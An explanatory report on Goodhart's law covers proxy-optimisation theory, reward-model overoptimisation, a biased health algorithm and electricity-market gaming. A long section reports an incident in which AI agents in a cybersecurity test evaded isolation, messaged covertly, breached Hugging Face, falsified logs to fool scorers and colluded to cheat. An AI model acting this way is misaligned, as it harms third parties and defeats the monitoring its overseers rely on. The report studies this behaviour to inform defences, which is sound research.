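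In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved results of this kind for several distributions. In their basic model, too, the score is the true value plus an independent error, and they study the options with the top fraction *α* of scores as *α* shrinks towards zero. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

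When true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors are exponential, the weak form holds. If the average error is 0.1, the expected true value of the top options climbs to 0.90 and stays there. When the errors follow a power law, with a density proportional to *x*<sup>−*β*</sup>, the strong form holds. (The proof requires that *β* is above 3, so that the variance is finite, and that *β* is not 4.) Among the top options, the correlation between score and true value becomes negative, and the expected true value rises, falls sharply and returns to the average of 0.5. In the plotted case, this happens even though the surrogate's correlation with true value across all options is above 0.9999.

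With normal distributions, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the correlation between score and true value among the top options slowly approaches zero. It falls because the top scores are close together, but the expected true value keeps rising, as it did in the example with 10,000 options. A heavy tail can help if it belongs to the true value. When both the true value and the error follow power laws and the true value has the heavier tail, the highest scores belong mostly to options whose true value is exceptional, and the correlation approaches 1.

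El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that, with a correlation of 0.99, selecting less than the top 14 per cent may be counterproductive. This is too cautious as a general rule, since the correlation in the normal example is only 0.71 and searching 10,000 options still helps. It works better as a warning for cases where the errors may have heavy tails.

If the error is independent of the true value, even the strong form cannot make the expected result worse than a random choice. A better option needs a smaller error to pass any cut-off, so it is always at least as likely to pass as a worse one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error does depend on the true value. Every option's error averages zero and has the same variance, but worse options have heavier-tailed errors. As the search becomes stricter, the expected true value of the selected option falls without limit.

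### Experiments with reward models

Developers of language models face this problem when they use a reward model, a program they train on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers people prefer. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. In reinforcement learning, developers instead adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores.

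Measuring the damage would normally require a great many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these judgements to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against the scores of a smaller model, the surrogate, and checked the results using the gold model's scores as a stand-in for true value.

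They measured optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from those of the original language model. For best-of-*n* it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. With *d* as the square root of this divergence, the gold score *R* followed two formulas:

- Best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*)
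- Reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

The constants *α* and *β* differ between the two methods, but in both *α* represents the early improvement and *β* the later damage. The best-of-*n* formula peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With invented values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, the peak would come at about 1,400 answers, and further search would lower the gold score. For reinforcement learning, the peak comes at *d* = e<sup>*α*/*β* − 1</sup>. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

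Larger reward models had a smaller *β*, so they reached higher peaks and could withstand more optimisation. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less: versions with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence and had about the same gap between surrogate and gold scores. Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, so divergence cannot be used to compare optimisation pressure between methods.

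Independent normal errors cannot explain these declines, because with such errors the true value would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation leads to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may give high scores to answers that are far too long, in which case its errors depend on the kind of answer.

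The gold model was itself a surrogate for human judgement, so the experiment could not capture the mistakes people make when they compare answers. Gao and colleagues also thought their formulas might fail for systems that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not.

### Later revisions

The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's choices. It used another language model, GPT-4, to judge quality, and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods.

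The evidence on heavy tails is more reassuring. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if a reward has heavy-tailed errors, a language model can earn an extremely high reward while being no more useful than before training, even when training penalises divergence from the original model. But the existing reward models they measured appeared to have light tails. They warn that future sources of reward may be different.

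Light tails do not make a wider search safe, however. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats best-of-*n* on questions with definite right answers as a contest between the highest-scoring correct and incorrect answers. The true value usually improves steadily if the correct answers have the heavier upper tail, but even normally distributed scores can lead to reward hacking if the scores of incorrect answers vary widely. For example, suppose half the answers are correct and scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for incorrect ones. An answer that scores 2 has a 67 per cent chance of being correct. At a score of 4 the chance is 14 per cent, and at 6 it is less than 0.1 per cent. Correct answers score higher on average, but a wide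 enough search will almost always return an incorrect one.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the assumption that errors are independent of the true value. They found that dependence did not change the nature of the effect when the errors and the true value both had light tails. In the example of correct and incorrect answers, however, errors that depend on correctness are enough to reverse the benefit of searching. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that improvement followed by decline is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. The decline cannot be inevitable for every reward model, because independent normal errors produce none.

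Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the amount of training data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, answers have independent, normally distributed true values with standard deviation *σ*, and only a fraction *p* of all possible answers is relevant to any one question. With *M* comparisons and a divergence of at most *K*, the average gain in true value cannot exceed

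*σ* √(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

The limit involving *K* arises because the highest value in a sample grows slowly as the sample gets larger. The other limit arises because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant, and the data contain no information about the rest. Once *K* reaches roughly log(*pM*), further search has no more information to use. Since best-of-*n* has a divergence of about log *n* − 1, developers should increase *n* roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

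To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000 and searched up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. The highest gold score grew roughly in line with √(log *M*), which rises by only 40 per cent over that 500-fold increase in data. The exact formula is less certain, because for the smallest reward model log *M* fitted almost as well as √(log *M*), and slightly better when the researchers added noise to the comparisons. Growth in proportion to *M* or √*M* fitted much worse. The gold model again stood in for people, and the researchers selected among existing answers without training a new language model.

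The theory's ideal surrogate scores each answer at its expected true value given all the comparisons, which is the correction that Smith and Winkler recommend. Choosing a higher-scoring answer then never lowers the expected true value, so too much search can waste effort but do no harm. Search can do harm with real reward models when they give high scores to unfamiliar answers that the data do not support.

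### Finding the turning point

More search helps when higher scores still indicate higher true value, as they do with independent normal errors. It achieves nothing once the score can no longer separate good options from bad ones, either because the errors are exponential or because the data have run out. It does harm when the highest scores increasingly belong to worse options than a narrower search would have found. This can happen when errors are heavy-tailed, or when they are light-tailed but vary more among bad options.

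Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the turning point in advance for a general-purpose AI system. They consider the strong form of Goodhart's law a plausible default under strong optimisation, and conclude that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise such systems. The claim about the turning point is reasonable where nobody can measure the true objective, because the same scores are compatible with many different errors. The claim about the default is weaker, because it relies on theorems about particular distributions, and because the reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured did not appear to have heavy tails.

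Developers can do better when they can check true value on a sample. Gao and colleagues predicted the effect of searching 60,000 answers from results for 1,000, but they had a gold score for every answer. *Tail Competition* offers a way to use reward scores alone to estimate the risk of searching too widely. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes a similar check on the tails of a reward model but requires independent verification against true answers. The best evidence comes from testing the answers the search selects, as in Ma and Zhao's audits. A developer can measure the true value of the top-scoring answer out of 10, 100 and 1,000, and stop widening the search when that value no longer rises.

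## How have surrogates been exploited in real systems?

Researchers and investigators have documented in detail at least three ways surrogates have failed in real systems. In American health care, designers left out something important without noticing. In the Californian electricity market, people learned to profit from a scoring rule. In a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, an AI system found a way to score well without doing its task.

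### A health score that measured spending

American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the largest of these tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019).

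The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, assuming these patients would benefit most. The software instead used the previous year's insurance records to predict what each patient's care would cost over a year. It did not use the patient's race. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th.

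Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3 per cent more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

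Yet the software did well at the task its developers had set, which was to predict spending. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059, so the predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but patients may still lack transport or time off work, distrust doctors, or receive worse treatment from them. Even a more accurate forecast of spending would therefore have underrated the needs of Black patients.

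To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of patients automatically put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

They also trained three new programs on the same kind of data, changing only what each program predicted. The table describes the patients each program placed in the top 3 per cent.

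| What the program predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A buyer who compared the programs by how well they found expensive patients would choose the first and see no sign of a problem. All three predicted all the outcomes reasonably well, but the choice between them almost doubled the share of Black patients in the group.

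Doctors who reviewed the scores corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who eventually joined the programme. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3 per cent, and the difference could easily be due to chance. If it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health from each band of scores, the share would have been 26.9 per cent.

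The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers to predict a mixture of health and cost instead, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. This was an early trial of the repair, before any hospital used it. The new target is still a surrogate, because a count of chronic conditions misses undiagnosed illnesses and doesn't measure which patients the programme would help most.

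The bias in this case came from a reasonable choice that much of the industry had made, not from anyone trying to game the score. Obermeyer and colleagues could find it only because they had the scores, the target and separate evidence about health. Outside researchers rarely get all three, because companies usually keep such software secret.

### Power plants that looked cheap

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs the state's wholesale electricity market. On the day before delivery, power plant owners submit prices, and software chooses which plants to run. The operator wanted reliable power at low cost. The weakness in this case was that its software judged a plant's cost by the prices its owner submitted.

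A rule called Bid Cost Recovery protected plant owners from losses. If CAISO told a plant to run and the market price turned out lower than the plant's bid, CAISO paid the difference. For example, a plant might bid $5,000 ($100 per megawatt-hour) to produce 50 megawatt-hours, its lowest workable output for an hour. If the market price was $30 per megawatt-hour, CAISO added a "make-whole" payment of $70 for each megawatt-hour.

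A subsidiary of the bank J.P. Morgan controlled several old gas-fired plants whose running costs were usually above the market price. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes what the subsidiary did with them. For the first eight months of 2010 it tried various ways of bidding for two units at Huntington Beach, but CAISO seldom used them and they lost money. In September it began a new strategy:

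1. For the first 91 megawatts, each unit's lowest workable output, it bid about $8,200 an hour. This came to $90 per megawatt-hour, twice the estimated cost and the most that the rules allowed.
2. For any further output, up to about 225 megawatts, it bid minus $30. In other words, it offered to pay CAISO to take the power.
3. On the day of delivery, it offered to buy back the further output for slightly more than the expected market price. CAISO often accepted and told the unit to run at its lowest output.

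The negative bids made an expensive plant look cheap. If CAISO took the full 225 megawatts for an hour, the total bid would be $8,199 − (134 × $30) = $4,179, or about $19 per megawatt-hour. Market prices averaged $30 to $35, so the software selected the plant. The buyback then removed the cheap part of the offer, so only the expensive part remained.

The recovery formula should have caught this, but it contained a factor that measured how much of the further output a unit had actually produced. The factor was 1 if the unit produced all of it and 0 if the unit ran at its lowest output. At 0, the formula largely ignored the negative bids, which would otherwise have reduced the make-whole payment. It also let the owner collect the full $90 on top of market revenue for the same power. FERC gives the accounts of one Huntington Beach unit for 22 September 2010:

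| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sales in the day-ahead market | $143,930 |
| Buying power back on the day | −$71,968 |
| Gas and other running costs | −$106,567 |
| **Result at market prices** | **−$34,605** |
| Bid Cost Recovery | $159,987 |
| **Result after recovery payments** | **$125,382** |

Over about six months, the two units lost $7.6 million at market prices but received $34.6 million in recovery payments. In October 2010, staff circulated a "blue sky" estimate that similar bids across the bank's Californian plants could earn $1.5 to $2.0 billion in profit by 2018.

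The bidding resembled a search by a computer program. The subsidiary received daily reports of what CAISO had accepted and at what price, and FERC's enforcement staff concluded that it used these to learn how the software would respond. The staff identified twelve strategies in California and the Midwest. One relied on the software planning only one day at a time. The subsidiary bid very low for the last hours of one day, so that its plants were running at midnight, and then bid $999 per megawatt-hour for the first two hours of the next. A large plant cannot shut down instantly, so CAISO had to pay $999 per megawatt-hour for power worth about $12.

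Two attempts in the Midwest failed. In one, the subsidiary stood to collect about $2.5 million for running a plant that would burn $123,000 of gas, but an employee of the grid operator noticed and overrode the software. In the other, the operator's rules already blocked the extra payments, and the subsidiary lost $139,000 in a day.

FERC approved a correction to the recovery formula, effective 25 March 2011, but the company then changed its bidding to exploit other rules. In 2011 and 2012 the two grid operators asked for urgent rule changes five times because of this one company. FERC says the company began ten of its twelve strategies during the investigation.

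In July 2013 the subsidiary agreed to pay a $285 million penalty and give up $125 million in alleged profits. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules. FERC's staff also concluded that the negative bids had displaced other plants and distorted market prices, and neither sum measures that harm.

A month earlier, FERC had allowed CAISO to recover overpayments caused by the faulty formula, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Grants CAISO's Request for Declaratory Order* (2013). The recovery was expected to total $52 million from several sellers, for overpayments dating back to April 2009. The overpayments therefore started 17 months before the new bidding began, so the formula was defective whether or not anyone set out to exploit it.

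As well as closing loopholes, FERC punished the bidding under a general ban on market manipulation, which Congress had authorised after the energy company Enron gamed the Californian market. FERC reasoned that no list of forbidden tactics could be complete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make the same point about the designers of reward functions.

### A cybersecurity test at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task in many steps. Hugging Face published a technical timeline of the break-in, and OpenAI published a technical report on its agents' part in it. Two employees of the testing organisation METR and a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research worked on METR's *Brief independent investigation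 of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each task, the agent must turn a specified weakness in a piece of software into a working attack. To prove success, it submits a "flag", a piece of data that it should be able to reach only by breaking in. OpenAI wanted to know whether its models could carry out such attacks themselves, and the models were instructed to use only the specified weakness. The flag was the surrogate, and according to METR, OpenAI did not check how an agent had obtained it.

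Many of the tasks may have had no honest solution. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, had never been solved by any model. METR cites an estimate by the test's creators that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be attacked through the specified weakness. The two figures measure different things, since an agent could obtain a correct flag without using that weakness.

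About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files, most of them about cheating. About 700 of the agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, these agents obtained passwords and other credentials, a limited amount of internal data and four private collections of code. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

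OpenAI had received warnings. On 27 June a security monitor flagged unusual activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found evidence linking its own agents to the break-in.

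### What the agents' training had rewarded

About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already publicly available.

OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that it had sometimes rewarded cheating. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a way to reach the hidden original, copied it and received a reward. Another had to publish a social media post with a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and also received a reward. Agents had also learned to pass notes to one another without permission, probably because OpenAI had rewarded collaboration in settings where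 it was allowed.

OpenAI reports that cheating increased over the training runs that produced the model, and that attempts to probe the surrounding computer system increased in at least one of them. In most cases of cheating, the model found answers on public websites or in old versions of code. OpenAI points out that users sometimes want the model to find a shortcut, which makes it hard to decide which shortcuts to discourage in training.

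Unsolvable tasks make this problem worse. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely. If an agent solves a task honestly in 50 per cent of attempts and cheats successfully in 1 per cent, cheating accounts for about 2 per cent of the rewarded attempts. When the task has no honest solution, cheating accounts for all of them, even if it succeeds only once in a thousand attempts. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty training tasks, but that the large scale of its training makes it hard to ensure every task has an intended solution.

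### Safeguards that OpenAI had switched off

OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the test without several protections included in its customers' versions. It left out the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work, the standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a reviewing model that checks risky actions before they happen. It also focused its monitoring of written reasoning on models its own staff used for coding, and monitored research tests less closely.

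After the incident, OpenAI built a new test of how often models attack computer systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the standing instructions and software from its products reduced the rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also ran the reviewing model on records of the incident and found that the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

These results suggest that ordinary users faced much less risk than the incident might imply, and show that the danger was greatest where OpenAI tested its most capable models. A developer that removes protections to measure a model's full ability has to rely on the test's isolation, and these agents were good at finding weaknesses in computer systems.

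### Disagreement about the agents' motive

OpenAI describes the break-in as an attempt to find the answers online. METR, whose evidence is more detailed, found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of finding records of other runs, which might show how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce a correct flag for any task, so they had little need to steal one. But they had read a published paper about ExploitGym, and they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would read the record of each run and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way.

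OpenAI was not using any such scorer. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had already worked out.

The difference affects how to prevent a repeat. If the agents were looking for answers, the remedy would be to hide the answers better. If METR is right, expecting a stricter check was enough to make hundreds of agents look for ways to fool it. Some tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, and others tried to alter records of their own actions. Adding a check can narrow the gap between a score and its purpose, but it also gives a capable system something new to exploit.

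OpenAI and METR also differ about those records. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors saw. METR found false entries in about 7 per cent of the records it received, which showed an agent running one command when it had run another. All of these entries were small and obvious tests of the technique. The two statements are hard to reconcile, though they may refer to different runs or logs. Both organisations agree that the agents were trying to fool automated scorers, and OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

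METR also describes agents that did not simply maximise their own scores. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others to cheat. Agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets were often recruited for this. One agent with a large budget left hesitated, then concluded in its written reasoning that its own chances were already close to zero and that a sacrifice was rational. Although OpenAI had scored each agent separately, the agents developed a way to exploit the test as a group.

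METR's investigation had limits. Its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. They had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. The same model had taken part in the attack, and METR found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked or whether the planned repairs were adequate, so its report cannot be used to check OpenAI's answers to those questions.

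OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The full combination may be rare, but OpenAI's report describes agents facing impossible tasks, probing their surroundings and leaving messages for one another in May, two months before the incident.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI disabled ExploitGym and stopped all work with the research model. Its other changes include:

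- tighter limits on network access, with several independent barriers around risky tests;
- automated monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions during training and testing, with the aim of alerting staff within 30 minutes;
- a rule that staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false;
- additional reward models that penalise unsafe behaviour during training, and thresholds for stopping a training run;
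- clearer rules about who can pause or end a test.

The additional reward models change the surrogate itself. The other measures mostly make exploitation easier to notice or limit the damage it can do.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI tested the claim on an incident it had already studied closely. Detection was also only part of the problem, because staff had learned of the agents' messages in June and let the test continue. The rule about pausing after 30 minutes addresses that failure more directly.

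### Why measured rates of reward hacking vary

The incident also shows why it is hard to say how common reward hacking is. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and if there were 20,000 or more, the 1,200 that used the message board were at most 6 per cent. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. Someone could describe the same models as mostly well behaved or almost uniformly willing to cheat, depending on which figure they used.

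A model's measured cheating rate depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93 per cent came from the 198 that no model had ever solved. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700. If a model cheated on 40 per cent of unsolvable tasks and 1 per cent of solvable ones, its cheating rate would be 1 per cent on a test with no unsolvable tasks, about 10 per cent on one with the proportion that ExploitGym may have, and 40 per cent on one with only unsolvable tasks. A test designed to tempt models to cheat therefore cannot show how often they do so in ordinary work, while ordinary tasks may not reveal what they do when they get stuck.

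OpenAI found that agents were also more likely to probe their surroundings, and eventually to join the message board, when they had longer to work. Some had far larger budgets than OpenAI's products offer. Instructions and other protections can matter even more, as the hundredfold reduction in OpenAI's later experiments suggests. Two tests of the same model can therefore give very different results.

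Measured rates also depend on what researchers count. METR classified at least 20 per cent of the agents in its records as clearly interested in altering those records. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and included some other ways of tampering with the scorer, were about 50 per cent. Severity can also change without much change in the overall rate. OpenAI found that during one training run the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly level, while the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply.

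This evidence does not show whether more capable models cheat more. A more capable model can find more ways to cheat, but it can also solve more tasks honestly, which leaves it much less reason to cheat. The research model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol and accounted for far more of the agents involved, so size alone probably does not explain the difference, though the research model's training in persistence and collaboration may. But neither report gives the number of agents of each kind that OpenAI launched, so nobody outside the company can calculate what share of either model's agents were involved.

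The rise in cheating during training has the same problem, because the model was presumably becoming more capable while also being rewarded for cheating, and OpenAI's figures do not separate the two effects. The incident gives better evidence of how capability affects the consequences of cheating. A weaker model with the same tendency to cheat might have looked for a shortcut and given up, whereas these agents found previously unknown flaws in commercial software and used them against another company. To find out whether capability also makes cheating more frequent, researchers would have to give weaker and stronger models the same tasks, time and instructions, and report the results separately for tasks that each model can solve honestly.

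## Can a surrogate be optimised with more caution?

Designers who know their surrogate is imperfect can still use it if they trust it less. They can hedge between several possible objectives, choose at random among good options, keep the system close to familiar behaviour, or restrict what it can decide. Most of these methods have mathematical guarantees, but these depend on something the designers must supply, such as a list of plausible objectives or a safe pattern of behaviour to start from.

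### Planning for the worst plausible objective

Worst-case optimisation starts with a set of objectives, any of which might be the true one. The designers score each option by its lowest value under any objective in the set, then choose the option with the highest score.

| | Value under objective 1 | Value under objective 2 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 12 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Plan B | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 5 |

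Plan A has the higher average, but plan B has the better worst case, since it is worth at least 5 whichever objective is true. If the objectives are equally likely, choosing plan B lowers the average by only half a point. But if plan A were worth 100 under objective 1, the rule would still select plan B, and the average would be 44.5 points lower than with plan A.

The guarantee covers only the objectives in the set. If the true objective is a third one, under which plan B is worth −20, the promised minimum of 5 does not hold. Adding every conceivable objective does not help, because almost any action will then score badly under some objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a result of this kind for their robot, which optimises some of the things a human values and ignores the rest. If the human knows only that the surrogate score will rise, they cannot rule out that the robot will raise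 a scored attribute slightly while cutting an omitted one by a huge amount. The decision with the best worst case is therefore to switch the robot off immediately, which avoids the harm but also gives up any benefit from using it.

The rule also requires a common zero point for all the objectives. Adding 10 to both plans' values under objective 2 makes the lowest values 10 for plan A and 6 for plan B, so the rule now picks plan A. Yet under each objective, the same plan is still better by the same amount. Designers can avoid this problem if they measure every option by its improvement on current practice, but they then have to decide what counts as current practice.

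### Choosing at random from the better options

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method called a quantiliser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) motivates the method with the example of a system that is meant to make money on the stock market and has no incentive to avoid causing a crash.

A quantiliser needs a base distribution *D*, which is a reasonably safe way of generating options at random, such as copying what people have done. It ranks the options by surrogate score, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks one of the remaining options at random, with the same relative probabilities as in *D*. If *D* copies people, the quantiliser imitates them when *q* = 1, and approaches choosing the highest-scoring option that people would ever choose as *q* approaches zero.

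Its guarantee takes two steps to derive. Discarding all but a fraction *q* of the distribution makes each remaining option at most 1/*q* times as likely as before, so the new probabilities *Q* satisfy *Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*. Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm from option *a* that the surrogate leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. Then

Σ *Q*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*) *c*(*a*)

The expected hidden harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution, or 100 times when *q* = 1 per cent. If one in a million ordinary choices leads to disaster, at most one in 10,000 of the quantiliser's choices will. The risk reaches this limit when all the disastrous options are in the top 1 per cent.

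*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) treats quantilisation as worst-case optimisation over every pattern of hidden harm that averages at most *k* under the base distribution. A quantiliser that samples from the top fraction *q* of that distribution, ranked by surrogate score, can guarantee its average surrogate score minus *k*/*q*. No other way of choosing can guarantee more than the best quantiliser.

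| Fraction kept (*q*) | Average surrogate score | Largest expected hidden harm | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 10 | −7.3 |

Keeping 20 per cent gives the best guarantee in the table. If *k* were 0.01, the best fraction would be about 3 per cent. To set *q* well, designers therefore need to know roughly how much hidden harm ordinary behaviour does, which the surrogate does not measure.

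The guarantee can fail when the surrogate omits benefits as well as harms. The hidden effects of ordinary choices might average to zero only because large benefits from some cancel large harms from others. A quantiliser might then keep the harmful choices and discard the beneficial ones that offset them. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has a guarantee. If hidden harm is limited but hidden benefit is not, either imitation or ordinary maximisation guarantees more than a quantiliser.

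The bound also weakens when a system makes many choices in a row. A system that selects from the top 1 per cent at each of three steps can make a particular sequence of actions a million times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Selecting among whole sequences avoids this but is harder. A quantiliser also can never choose something that its base distribution would not produce, so one whose base distribution imitates people is poorly suited to finding a cure that nobody has thought of.

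Carey tested quantilisers on three computer games with altered scores. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but the surrogate rewarded it for leaning forwards, and a system trained on it leaned until it fell over. Quantilisers trained on human play got better true results than full optimisation in all three games. A quantiliser that kept the top 1 per cent of human attempts also clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. One of those was a pinball game, the only game in which the guarantee applied. The guarantee describes an exact quantiliser, and Carey's programs could only approximate one from a limited number of recorded games.

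### Staying close to known behaviour

Developers of language models usually limit optimisation with a penalty for departing from a reference policy *π*<sub>0</sub>, such as the model before its final training. They look for the policy *π* that maximises

E[*U*(*π*)] − *β* *D*<sub>KL</sub>(*π* ‖ *π*<sub>0</sub>)

Here *U* is the surrogate score and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

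*D*<sub>KL</sub>(*π* ‖ *π*<sub>0</sub>) = Σ *π*(*x*) log(*π*(*x*)/*π*<sub>0</sub>(*x*))

The penalty is meant to keep the system near the kinds of answer on which its reward model is most reliable.

A quantiliser limits how much more likely each option can become, but this penalty limits only an average. Suppose training raises an answer's chance of appearing from one in a billion to one in a thousand. The divergence is about 0.013, less than a tenth of the divergence produced by writing two answers and keeping the better one. A quantiliser with *q* = 1 per cent could raise the chance to at most one in ten million.

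Kwa and colleagues use this weakness to show how the penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare. Suppose the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*³. A policy can raise the chance of an error above some large value *t* to 10/*t* while otherwise behaving almost exactly as before.

| Errors made more likely | Chance before | Chance after | Rise in average score | KL divergence | Square root of χ² divergence |
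|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | about 15 | 1.1 | 100 |
| Above 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | about 15 | 0.15 | 316 |
| Above 1 million | 1 in 10<sup>18</sup> | 1 in 100,000 | about 15 | 0.0003 | 10,000 |

The policy in the bottom row gets the same extra score as the one in the top row, with almost no KL penalty. It is no more useful than the reference policy, because it behaves the same way 99,999 times out of 100,000. A policy could not get this extra score with so small a penalty if the errors were light-tailed. If they followed an exponential distribution with mean 1, giving errors above 1,000 a 1 per cent chance would require a KL divergence of about 10 instead of 0.15.

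Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without limit if the errors and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit. However, they doubt that real errors are independent of true value. They also note that the useless policies are only one way to earn a high score, so training might not find them.

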